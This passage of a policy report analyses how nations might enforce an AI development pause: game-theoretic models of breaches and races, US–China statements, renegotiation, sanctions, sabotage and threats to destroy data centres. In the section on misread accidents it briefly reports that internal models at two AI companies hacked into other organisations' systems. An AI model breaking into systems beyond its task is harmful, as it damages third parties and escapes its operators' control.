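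Daniel Kokotajlo of the Plan A team discussed this criticism on an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a law and national security publication. He agreed that a race after the deal broke down would be faster, but guessed that ten times as much compute gives only about three times the speed. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would make the explosion ten times faster, shortening a year to about five weeks. This is close to Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Forethought's post objected that some steps take a fixed amount of time. Extra chips will not speed up an experiment that needs a week to produce a result, so squeezing a year of research into a day would mean avoiding nearly every such delay on the first attempt. This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme figures, but a weaker reason to doubt the fivefold or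 tenfold ones.

An agreement like Gan's would fail even at Kokotajlo's figure. If the response window became ten times shorter, deterrence would take ten times as much monitoring, but in the baseline the two countries would pay for only 1.7 times the initial amount. Under Plan A, inspectors inside the large training centers might notice a violation within days, whereas detection under Gan's agreement would take years on average. Davidson thinks days could still be too slow, because by then the explosion might be over or the violator might have copied its model and methods to a safe place.

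Gan and Davidson disagree more deeply about whether a faster race is more dangerous. In Gan's hazard formula, the danger from training stronger systems depends on how much capability a country gains. Speed adds to this danger only by leaving less time to learn about safety, and countries in a faster race also spend less time at each dangerous level. Extra compute therefore does little to offset the benefits of safety research. Davidson expects speed itself to increase the risk of losing control, by an amount that depends on how high the risk already was. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly increase the risk. But if the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra compute could increase it greatly.

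Davidson's argument therefore matters most for the paradox when a government starts out fairly optimistic. Such a government would have raced if another cheated on the first day of the pause, but after several years of chip building it might find a race too frightening. A pessimistic government would not have raced even at the start. However, the build-up would also make a lone violator more dangerous, which leaves less reason to do nothing.

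### Limiting hardware first

Davidson's alternative is to ban new chip factories and data centers at the start and let capabilities improve slowly through software. Less compute would accumulate, so if the deal failed, the resulting race would be slower.

Davidson acknowledges that limiting hardware first has a serious drawback. With plenty of compute, developers can run very large models that reason in readable text. With less, they would have to get more out of smaller models, which might reason in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read. Better software is also easier to steal than chips, so it would help a covert project more. Davidson still leans toward starting with hardware limits, mainly because they are easier to reverse than a chip buildup, which governments could undo only by destroying valuable property.

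The Plan A team prefers progress to come from hardware, as long as that progress can be undone. On the podcast, Kokotajlo relied on the plan's threat to destroy the new data centers. Destroying them would return both sides to roughly the compute they started with. Kokotajlo said Plan A would still be possible without this safeguard, but riskier.

In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one commenter proposed going further than Davidson by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need, and estimated that restarting a race would then take 10 to 20 years. Someone who appears to be one of the plan's authors replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but warned that hidden chips would matter more. Under Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 chips would have little strategic value because it would hold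 a tiny share of the world's chips. In a world that had dismantled its chip industry, the same project might eventually be the first to automate AI research. The commenter answered that both governments would be too afraid of AI to try this, that spies would probably find the project, and that most of its chips would wear out after about five years.

Limiting hardware gives the injured country more time to respond to a breach, but it can make even a small hidden cluster a large breach. It also makes racing a slow punishment. The injured country could safely start rebuilding its chip industry, but the violator might not worry much about a race that was ten years away.

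### The same breach in different years

Suppose the follower secretly develops AI at full speed for three months and then stops. If the harm is proportional to the share of the catch-up time that those three months cover, the breach does 25% of the harm of a breakout if it begins at the start of the pause, 35% at month 12 and 52% at month 24. The harm roughly doubles because growing compute shortens the time the follower needs to catch up.

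Whether a violator's rival would race depends on how dangerous a race has become. The table combines the catch-up times with the falling risks from Gan's simulation. It assumes that a lone violator is half as dangerous as a race, as in the baseline, and that keeping to the pause carries a 2.3% risk.

| Month | Danger of a race | Size of the three-month breach, as a share of a breakout | Largest breach that goes unanswered | Does the rival race if it finds out? |
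|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 25% | All of it | No |
| 12 | 27% | 35% | 65% | No |
| 24 | 7% | 52% | 38% | Yes |

At the start, the violator could run its program for as long as it liked without provoking a race. By month 12 it would have to stop after about five and a half months to avoid one, and by month 24 after about two. The risk to the violator is smaller than these limits suggest, because its rival has to find the program first. At the highest rate of monitoring the countries would accept in the baseline, inspectors have only a 15% chance of finding it within three months. By month 24 inspectors might not be looking at all, since the baseline agreement is no longer worth keeping.

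If Davidson is right about speed, the threat to race could instead weaken as a pause lengthens. Suppose a government puts the danger of a race at 10% when the pause begins. With the same inputs, it would race in response to any breach more than 42% as harmful as a breakout. If several years of chip building raised its estimate to 60%, it would not race even in response to a full breakout. A violator would then be safer waiting, whereas in Gan's simulation it is safer breaching early. To decide when to breach, the violator would have to guess whether its rival thought safety research was reducing the danger faster than new chips were increasing it.

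## Whether a violator can count on the other side not to race

So far, both countries have had the same estimate of the danger and have known each other's views, but real governments have to guess. The paradox requires each side to believe that racing would be catastrophic and to know that the other believes it too. Whether a breach is safe depends on what the injured side believes and whether the violator knows it. The violator's own belief affects whether it would have signed an agreement and how much it would lose by misjudging its rival.

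### Four combinations of belief

Suppose a worried government puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 60%, an unworried one puts it at 20%, and the other inputs stay at Gan's baseline. The entries below follow from Gan's formulas, which Gan applies only to countries with the same beliefs.

| Who thinks racing is catastrophic | Would there be an agreement? | Is a small breach safe? | Is a breakout safe? |
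|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Probably | Yes | Yes, if a lone violator seems much less dangerous than a race |
| Only the violator | Only if its rival expects a close race or gets something in return | Less safe than in the other agreements | No |
| Only the injured side | Possibly, though the violator may sign in bad faith | Yes | Yes, if the violator knows its rival is worried |
| Neither | Unlikely | Depends on how much each side values the agreement | No |

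When both governments are worried about advanced AI, both want an agreement, but it is hard to enforce. A worried government would choose mutual restraint, worth 2.5, over a race it was certain to win, worth 1.2. But if the other side broke the agreement, it would also rather wait than race, so only the violator's own fear of advanced AI protects the agreement.

If only the violator is worried, its rival may not want an agreement. An unworried government that expects to win 70% of control in a race values the race at 2.24, almost as much as restraint, and it would rather race if it expected to win more than 78%. If it signs anyway, it has little to lose by leaving. At 70%, it would race in response to any breach more than 14% as harmful as a breakout. That threshold would be 47% if it expected to win only half of control. A worried country therefore takes the greatest risk when it cheats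 on a confident rival.

The violator does best in the opposite case, where it is unworried and its rival is worried. It can sign the agreement, let it hold the rival back, and cheat. It also loses less if the rival races after all. With these numbers, an unworried government would attempt a breakout if it put the chance of a race in reply below 44%, while a worried one would do so only below 25%.

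If neither side is worried, they might still agree to limits to save money or satisfy voters, but they would have little reason to follow them.

### What a signature reveals

A government that signs an agreement prefers mutual restraint to a race, but it may still prefer racing to waiting once its rival has broken out. In Gan's baseline, a government would sign whether it put the danger of a race at 20% or 80%, but it would leave a breakout unanswered only if it put that danger above 53%.

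Suppose the violator knows only that its rival's estimate lies between 20% and 80%, and treats every figure in that range as equally likely. The chance that the rival would not race is then 44% after a full breakout, 71% after a breach three quarters as harmful, and 97% after a breach half as harmful. A violator that knows this little about its rival can therefore count on it not to race after a small breach, but not after a full breakout.

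Some of this tolerance comes from Gan's high figure for development costs. If racing cost no more than pausing, a government would tolerate a breach a tenth the size of a breakout only if it put the danger of a race above 16%. The whole range in the example is above that threshold, but a very optimistic government's estimate would not be.

The violator can't simply ask. A worried government that wants to deter cheating has every reason to sound ready to race.

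### What happens to a country that waits

Published models of the AI race differ on how a frightened government would behave, largely because they are built on different assumptions about what it can preserve by not racing.

Katzke and Futerman are the most hopeful. They argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence risks war between great powers, loss of control over the system, and an extreme concentration of power inside the winning country. A state that sees these dangers would hold back as long as it believed its rival was doing the same. Their description fits payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, and, if only one races, 2 for that state and 0 for the other. With these numbers, a state should keep to the limits if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect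 and that the agreement would need little enforcement.

They expect a state to race if its rival does, because they assume that states consider being at an adversary's mercy a worst case, as bad as human extinction. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers a Chinese superintelligence equally bad whether or not China can control it, so it takes the smaller risk and builds its own. A violator attempting a breakout should therefore expect a race. But a small breach doesn't put either state at the other's mercy, and a state that raced over one would be giving up an outcome worth 10 for one worth 1.

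In RAND's model, by Abraham and colleagues, a country also races if its rival does, because holding back would not reduce the shared harm. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 20% chance of coming first. Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's chance from 50% to 80%, a gain worth 2.4. If the shared harm is below 2.4, both countries accelerate. If it is above 2.4, mutual caution is also stable, because neither country gains by accelerating first. But once one country has accelerated, the other gains 2.4 by following, however large the harm.

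Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated version of their model in which AGI (AI that can do most human cognitive work) might arrive in any round. Countries can then adopt a "grim trigger", under which both accelerate permanently if either accelerates for a single round. That would make every breach dangerous, but countries in the model have only two speeds, so even a brief acceleration is a serious breach and the model doesn't cover minor ones.

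The bleakest result comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two countries are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do so. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of deployment, D the harm from a catastrophe and π the probability that the system is safe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
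- following: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both lines and cancels, so a country gains by going first whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is. To expect to come out ahead overall, it would need πV to exceed I plus the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". In an invented example, deployment costs 1, the system is 50% likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100. A country then needs a prize worth 102 to break even but will deploy for anything above 2. Raising the loss to 1,000 raises the break-even prize to 1,002 but leaves the deployment threshold at 2.

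If Tan is right, the paradox does not apply to an AI race. Tan contrasts the race with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike survives, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to refrain. A country that waits in the AI race shares the catastrophe anyway, so it would always respond to a breakout by racing.

This may not carry over to a restraint agreement, for two reasons. First, the model compares going first with coming second and omits the case where both countries keep waiting, which is the purpose of an agreement. Tan acknowledges that the model, unlike RAND's, assumes the race is already under way. Second, Tan assumes that a system becomes safer the longer developers work on it before deployment, but the comparison holds that time fixed. The violator may hurry if the other country races in reply. Under Tan's safety formula, with an illustrative learning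 rate of 0.5 per year, four years of work leave a 14% chance of catastrophe and two years leave 37%. If racing in reply halves the time, the catastrophe terms no longer cancel, and waiting again has some value.

Tan's most useful addition may be a version in which each country thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. The benefit of going first then grows by D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. In the example above, if a country thinks its own system is 60% likely to be safe and its rival's 50%, the benefit grows by 10, so the country would deploy even if winning were worth nothing. A violator that knows its rival is terrified of AI therefore also has to know whether the rival considers the violator reckless, because if it does, its fear is a reason to race.

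Tan also expects the effect of inspections to change over time. Early on, reliable monitoring reassures a country that its rival is years from finishing, so it can concentrate on safety. Near the end, a lagging country can see from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and it may rush out an unsafe system in self-defense. A breach that would draw little reaction early on could therefore start a race near the end.

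In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, a frightened country sometimes holds back after its rival races, because a country that pauses can still win safely. Applying their formulas to two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest gives three ranges.

| Harm of a catastrophe, as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
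|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race | Race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause | Race |
| Above 8.9 | Pause | Pause |

At ratios above 8.9, a breakout would go unanswered, but neither country would attempt one because the temptation disappears at 1.6. Two equal countries with the same beliefs therefore never face the paradox in this model. It can appear when one country has a large lead, as in the "Subversion" case, or when beliefs differ. For example, if the violator believes the ratio is 1 and its rival believes it is 10, the violator races and the rival keeps pausing. Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs to future work, so they did not test this example. The upper threshold also depends heavily on how confident countries are that a sprint would succeed. It falls from 8.9 to 2.2 if the model's measure of technological uncertainty doubles.

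All four models allow only two choices, so none directly covers a small breach. For a breakout, I would put more weight on the two questions on which they differ than on any one result. Those questions are whether a reply adds to the danger and what a country has left if it doesn't reply.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

American officials have mostly described losing to China as the greater danger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the risks that way in June 2026, according to Seth (2026) in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On September 8 he rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The remark appears in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which urges the two governments to discuss slowing down. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China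 rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that Bessent also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won.

China's government has not asked for a pause either. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its foreign ministry pushed back in September against American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". President Xi Jinping has said that AI must remain "always under human control". A post by the state broadcaster CCTV set out conditions for talks, starting with a distinction between real security threats and mere technological competition.

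The two governments are nevertheless talking about AI, in a dialogue that came out of a summit in Beijing in May. On September 20 the United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Trump and Xi agreed to the system later that month, though Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Bessent said the dialogue would also cover ways of testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

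After the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*. China's account repeated the phrase about human control.

If Bessent meant what he said, the United States would probably race in response to a Chinese breakout, because a government that thinks nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory sees very little value in waiting. It might also react sharply to smaller breaches, because it believes it is ahead. But a government could say that America can't pause because China won't whether it wanted to race regardless or would gladly stop if China did. The Center for American Progress similarly notes that Chinese cooperation might or might not change Washington's position. A government privately afraid of a race could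 also say it to avoid looking weak before negotiations.

Xi's remarks are equally ambiguous, because a country can insist on human control while developing AI as fast as possible. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders probably worry more about an American laboratory rushing out a dangerous model than about their own companies. This is an outsider's guess, but if it is right, Tan's version with unequal safety may describe Beijing better than the simpler models do.

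The alert system is better evidence, but it shows only that both governments accept that an AI incident could cause trouble between them and are willing to set up a channel to deal with it. That is much weaker than believing that a race would probably end in catastrophe, let alone knowing that the other side believes it. In late 2026 the two governments seem closest to the case in which neither is worried enough to stop, where an agreement is also unlikely. Governments that did sign one would presumably have changed their minds, so today's statements are a poor guide to how they would respond to a breach.

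### Races that nobody chooses

A violator that judges its rival's beliefs correctly is protected only against a deliberate decision to race. The two countries could still drift into a race through smaller decisions that each seemed reasonable to the people making them.

AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often wrong, so two governments can look at the same program and disagree about who is ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry that such a disagreement could lead to war, but it could also restart a race. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, while Bessent treats it as settled that China won't stop. One of these judgments may be mistaken, and American policy already depends on Bessent's.

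Accidents could be misread too. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked into other organizations' systems. If an American model broke into Chinese computers while an agreement was in force, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack or for proof of a secret program. An alert channel would help if the officials receiving the message could judge whether it was true. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* questions whether either government is ready to do so, because the people who know how to evaluate frontier models are not the people with authority. An earlier AI dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024, did not continue after the American administration changed.

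Even if misread evidence doesn't lead a government to race outright, it might lead it to prepare, by stockpiling chips or keeping a large training run ready to start. The rival's inspectors would see the preparations and recommend that their own government prepare too.

Companies could move even faster than governments. American and Chinese laboratories compete with domestic rivals as well as with each other. If one expected the agreement to collapse, it might begin a prohibited run to avoid starting last, and its domestic rivals would have the same reason to follow. The events of July show how hard it is for companies to hold back alone. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on their new models after the incidents but largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Both said they favored coordinated pacing, and neither adopted a formal pause. But governments can intervene, as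 the US government did when, according to the Center for American Progress, it used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. A company-led race would therefore also require a government that was slow or unwilling to act.

The other side might not want to hold back if restraint had become unpopular. Roussel and colleagues point out that American leaders compete for office every four years, and that what helps them win may differ from what serves the country. Opponents could easily attack a president who had proof of Chinese cheating and did nothing. Based on the numbers, this seems to matter mostly for large breaches. For a worried government, waiting after a breakout is worth 0.6 and racing 0.4, so a political penalty of just over 0.2 for looking weak would be enough to start a race. After a breach a tenth as harmful, waiting is worth 2.31, and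 the penalty would have to be more than nine times as large.

Small breaches are more likely to do damage by eroding trust. With the payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap*, a state needs only 11% confidence that its rival will hold back when mutual restraint is worth 10. If costly inspections and tolerated cheating reduce that value to 3, it needs 50%. Repeated breaches lower both the value of the agreement and each side's confidence in the other, so two states could reach the point where each expects the other to race even if no single breach was serious enough to cause it. A violator might deliberately exploit this danger, as in the brinkmanship reading of the nuclear paradox, but it would run the same risk as its rival.

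Even a small chance of an unintended race could make a small breach not worth attempting. If a breach a tenth the size of a breakout brings a tenth of the gain, the violator gains 0.07. A race would leave a worried violator 2.1 worse off, so the breach is worth attempting only if the chance of starting one is below about 3%. For an unworried violator, the limit is about 7%. If early breaches bring more than their share of the gain, as under Gan's square-root assumption, the worried violator's limit rises to nearly 10%. Nobody has a good estimate of the actual chance. For a single hidden cluster, it may well be lower than any of these figures, particularly if nobody finds the cluster, but ten breaches with a 3% risk each would together have about a one-in-four chance of starting a race.

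## Punishments short of racing

So far, this report has considered only whether a country would race in response to a breach. But two rival states would deal with each other for years, so to protect future restraint, a country might punish even a breach it could safely ignore.

### Repeated dealings and renegotiation

Suppose the two countries face Gan's four payoffs every year, an extension of a model that covers only one round, and agree to race forever after any breakout. The violator gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 in the year it breaks out, and 1.0 in every later year. How much the later years matter depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a country gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. The threat deters a breakout if

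2.5 ≥ (1 − δ) × 3.2 + δ × 1.0,

which holds when δ is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 0.32. A government would comply even if it cared only a third as much about next year as about this one.

After a breach, both countries have a reason not to carry out the threat. Racing would give each of them 1.0 a year, while restraint would still give each 2.5, so both would gain 1.5 a year by agreeing to cancel the punishment. Patience makes the threat more frightening, but it also gives both sides more reason to drop it, because patient countries gain the most from cancelling. With a discount factor of 0.9, each side would lose the equivalent of 15 today by racing forever, six times the value of a year's restraint.

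Game theorists call this renegotiation. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) calls a plan "weakly renegotiation-proof" if neither player ever gains by departing from it alone, and if it never leads to a future that is worse for both players than some other future in the same plan. A plan that punishes cheating with permanent racing fails the second condition, because it also includes a future of mutual restraint. The definition is not very demanding, since two countries that race every year whatever happens also meet it, as their plan contains only one future.

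Some punishments do pass. In the prisoner's dilemma, Farrell and Maskin use a punishment of fixed length, in which the cheater cooperates while the other side defects, and with Gan's payoffs one year of this would deter a breakout if the discount factor were at least 0.37. A violator could also pay compensation, for instance by handing over some of its chips, so that the injured side gained by insisting on the penalty. (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, corrected a step in Farrell and Maskin's general proof, but the one-year example does not depend on it.)

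These punishments work only if the violator would rather accept a penalty than lose the agreement, and if the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. A successful breakout might permanently settle who controls advanced AI, and a catastrophe would end those dealings altogether, so the reasoning applies better to small breaches than to large ones.

People do renegotiate when they get the chance, but the result differs from what theory predicts. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) had university students play a two-period game modeled on price-fixing. In the first period, two players who both chose the high price earned 60 each, while one who undercut the other could earn 114. In the second, they earned 120 each if both chose the high price and 30 each if both chose the low one. Cooperating in both periods therefore earned each player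 180. A cheater who was punished with low prices would earn 144, but one who was forgiven would earn 234. If players can talk between the periods, in theory they will always agree to forgive, so nobody should cooperate in the first period.

In fact, cooperation was highest and steadiest among the players who could talk between periods. They did try to renegotiate. After one player had cheated on an agreement, someone proposed full cooperation in 89% of the conversations, and 64% of those pairs achieved it, which left strong financial incentives to cheat. Cooper and Kühn explain that talking also let players scold each other. Of the players who had been cheated, 73% rebuked the cheater, one of them with "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". Most players rarely cheated, presumably to avoid being rebuked. About a quarter of players cheated on half their agreements and ignored the rebukes.

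Injured players often forgave even when forgiveness made cheating profitable, which supports the worry about permanent racing. The substitute punishment is less likely to carry over to governments. Cooper and Kühn doubt that it works as well between companies, where people decide in groups and may care more about their colleagues than about a rival's opinion. Officials in Washington and Beijing are in much the same position. In a follow-up experiment that allowed only preset messages, and so no insults, the chance to renegotiate made little difference.

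### A reply at every level

NATO faced a version of this problem in the 1950s, when it relied heavily on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. As the Soviet Union built up its own arsenal, that threat became hard to believe as a response to a limited attack. In 1967 the alliance adopted flexible response, a strategy with three stages. NATO would first try to defend at the level the attacker had chosen. If that failed, it would deliberately escalate, possibly with a limited use of nuclear weapons. The last stage was general nuclear war.

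This is the standard answer to the stability–instability paradox. If one side has a reply it would actually carry out at each level of aggression, the other can't find a level at which attacking is safe. But the approach is expensive, and NATO's members never supplied all the conventional forces it called for. Some European governments also feared that a strong conventional defense would signal American reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. Nobody knows how well it would have worked, because the Soviet Union never attacked.

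Under an AI agreement, a graded response would have to harm the injured country less than the losses it could be expected to prevent. Racing in response to the first of the ten small breaches described earlier made sense only if the other nine were very likely to follow. A sanction that harmed the injured country by 0.1 would be worthwhile if it made those nine breaches just six percentage points less likely.

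The table compares the main options. The entries are rough judgments, because no government has yet used any of these measures to enforce an AI agreement.

| Reply | Cost to the punisher | Effect on the risk of an AI catastrophe | Speed | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching breach | Low | Raises it somewhat | Weeks to months | Only partly, since researchers keep what they learn |
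| Extra inspections, suspended benefits | Low | None, or lowers it | Days | Yes |
| Surrender of chips | Low, if the violator agrees | Lowers it | Weeks | Yes |
| Sanctions and chip controls | Moderate | Small | Months to years | Mostly |
| Covert sabotage | Low to moderate, more if exposed | Lowers it, unless the violator retaliates | Days, with preparation | Mostly |
| Strikes on data centers | Very high | Lowers it, but risks war | Hours to days | No |
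| Racing | High | Raises it a lot | Months | Only partly |

The simplest reply to a breach is to match it. If Beijing does one training run at twice the limit, Washington does the same. Suppose the effects of a breach are proportional to its size, so that one a tenth as large as a full breakout leaves the violator 0.07 better off and the injured side 0.19 worse off. If the injured side matches it, both countries move a tenth of the way from restraint to a race, and each is 0.15 worse off than under full restraint. The injured side has a reason to reply because matching cuts its loss from 0.19 to 0.15, and the violator ends up losing rather than gaining.

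But matching a violation is a smaller version of racing, and it fails under the same conditions. If the danger of a race is 60%, a country that matches ends up 0.21 worse off than under mutual restraint, compared with 0.19 if it does nothing. A government too frightened to race would also be too frightened to match. If the violator keeps going and the other country keeps matching, both are fully racing after ten rounds.

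Punishments short of racing don't advance AI development, so fear of AI is no reason to avoid them. Suspending benefits burdens the punisher least, but it works only if the violator would miss them. MIRI's proposed agreement, by Scher and colleagues, could give members security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These would matter a great deal to a small country but much less to the United States or China, which have their own. Sanctions can hurt a large country, but a government can threaten only those it has not already imposed. Two countries that restrict each other's trade in chips before signing an agreement have less left to withhold afterward.

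MIRI's draft puts many of these measures in order. A country accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If the executive council finds a violation, it can impose further monitoring or restrictions, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. To stop an attempt to build superintelligence, any member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centers. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must say publicly what would make it stop, and other members promise not to retaliate.

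The draft has a serious weakness if its two leading members are in dispute. A challenge inspection of a suspected site requires consensus on the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence, which the draft permits. These articles also don't match penalties to the size of a breach. That leaves room for judgment but also lets a violator hope for the mildest penalty.

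### Why an equal reply is too weak

A violator that is certain to be caught gains nothing if its rival simply takes back whatever it won. If it might escape detection, the penalty has to be larger. Let *G* be the gain from an unanswered breach, *q* the chance that the rival detects it in time, and *P* the penalty, measured from what the violator would have had if nobody had replied. The breach is worth *G* − *q* × *P* on average, so deterrence requires

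*P* ≥ *G* ÷ *q*.

At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to be ten times the gain to deter cheating. The same rule gives the 32% chance of detection that deters a full breakout in Gan's baseline.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Penalty needed for a breach a tenth the size of a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.14 |
| 32% | 3.1 | 0.22 |
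| 15% | 6.7 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 20 | 1.40 |

A matching breach by the injured side lowers the violator's payoff by 0.22, from a gain of 0.07 to a loss of 0.15. That deters the violator only if the chance of detection is at least 32%, and inspectors would have at most a 15% chance of finding a three-month project. Racing would lower the violator's payoff by 1.57, enough to deter a small breach even at a 5% chance of detection, but the injured side wouldn't race over one. A useful penalty therefore has to fall between the two. It must be several times harsher than the breach but do little harm to the country that imposes it.

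False accusations raise the penalty needed to deter cheating. If a country that complies still faces a chance *f* of punishment, complying is less attractive, so the penalty must be at least *G* ÷ (*q* − *f*). With a 10% chance of catching a violator and a 5% chance of punishing an innocent country, the penalty must be twenty times the gain instead of ten. An innocent country would then regularly suffer very harsh punishments, which might be reason enough not to sign.

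Penalties much larger than the offense also conflict with ordinary ideas of fairness. Scher and colleagues require Protective Actions to be "necessary and proportionate", and a penalty ten times the size of the offense will not look proportionate to the country being punished. One alternative is to let inspectors who find an illegal cluster examine years of records and penalize the violator for every illegal run they uncover, so each penalty can be modest while the total is still large. Another is to raise the penalty with each repeat offense, which directly targets salami tactics. Both are easier to justify than a huge penalty for one unapproved run, although the first depends on records that the violator may have destroyed.

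### Sabotage

Sabotage slows the violator without speeding anyone else up, so it might seem to escape the paradox. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals could disrupt an attempt at AI dominance with anything from covert interference in training runs to physical attacks on data centers. They recommend that states agree in advance on how such measures would escalate, build data centers away from cities, and let each other see inside them.

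In Gan's payoffs, an injured country returns to 2.5 if sabotage succeeds and fully restores the agreement. If sabotage fails, the country gets 0.6, the same as if it had waited. Setting aside the cost of the operation, sabotage needs only a 21% chance of success to be a better reply than racing. That required chance falls as a race becomes more dangerous, so governments that are more afraid of a race should find sabotage more attractive and carrying out a threat to race less attractive.

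The risk of punishing a breach depends on the method. A cyberattack that quietly corrupts a training run might carry little risk and could be a believable response even to a small breach. A missile strike on a Chinese or American data center would be an attack on a nuclear power. A government considering one would face Snyder's original problem, in which the fear of nuclear war protects the side that commits the smaller offense.

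Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, as quoted in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), object that the threat of sabotage is "unilateral and coercive" and warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. They also argue that sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. David Abecassis of MIRI makes a similar point.

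Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, and that sabotaging one is self-defense. In their view, the danger of miscalculation comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They argue that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which leaves less for research. Its rivals could reserve their harshest threats for the riskiest methods, such as letting AI systems run AI research without human involvement, and so steer the state toward safer ones. If the state ignored the early, milder attacks, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

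RAND's point about deterrence is a special case of the penalty formula. Sabotage that destroys only the illegal project removes the violator's gain and adds little loss beyond the money already spent, so *P* is about equal to *G*. Such a penalty deters only a violator that is almost sure to be caught. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can still be worthwhile, but mostly because it stops the project. To deter a country that expects to escape detection nine times out of ten, the attacks would have to extend well beyond the illegal cluster to the country's lawful data centers, which would be more provocative and make retaliation more likely.

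Sabotage also depends on knowing what to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns of two errors: missing signs of a real advance and mistaking normal activity for a threat. A restraint agreement should reduce both, since inspectors could compare what they find with a declared list of facilities. It would help less with small breaches, which are often ambiguous even when inspectors have seen them.

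Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also question the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. One of their concerns is that a state may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage works whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur. Unattributed sabotage can stop a project, but it is a poor signal when used as punishment, because a violator whose training run failed mysteriously might blame its own engineers and start again.

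Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with critics about red lines, the actions that would trigger sabotage. They think some vagueness helps, and note that no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response. Vagueness may well discourage large offenses, where a mistake could be fatal, but it seems less suited to small ones, since a violator can start far below any plausible line and learn from the response, as children do at the water's edge in Schelling's story.

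### Destroying data centers

Plan A relies on a more drastic version of the same threat. Under Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, as Forethought's Tom Davidson describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country to keep running. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop the messages and destroy the data centers.

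Davidson doubts that China would go through with it, for much the same reason that a state would not answer a border raid with nuclear war. Once the United States has cheated, China can destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or it can race and keep them. Fear of retaliation is useful in the nuclear case because it stops each side from striking first, but here it would stop the injured side from carrying out the punishment that the deal depends on.

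The punishment would also be enormous. The violator could quickly rebuild its data centers, so China would have to destroy chip factories too, and then the automated industry that could build new factories. By that stage of Plan A, Davidson writes, that would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He cites Nvidia's success in lobbying the American government to remove export controls on its chips as a smaller example of the pressure leaders would face.

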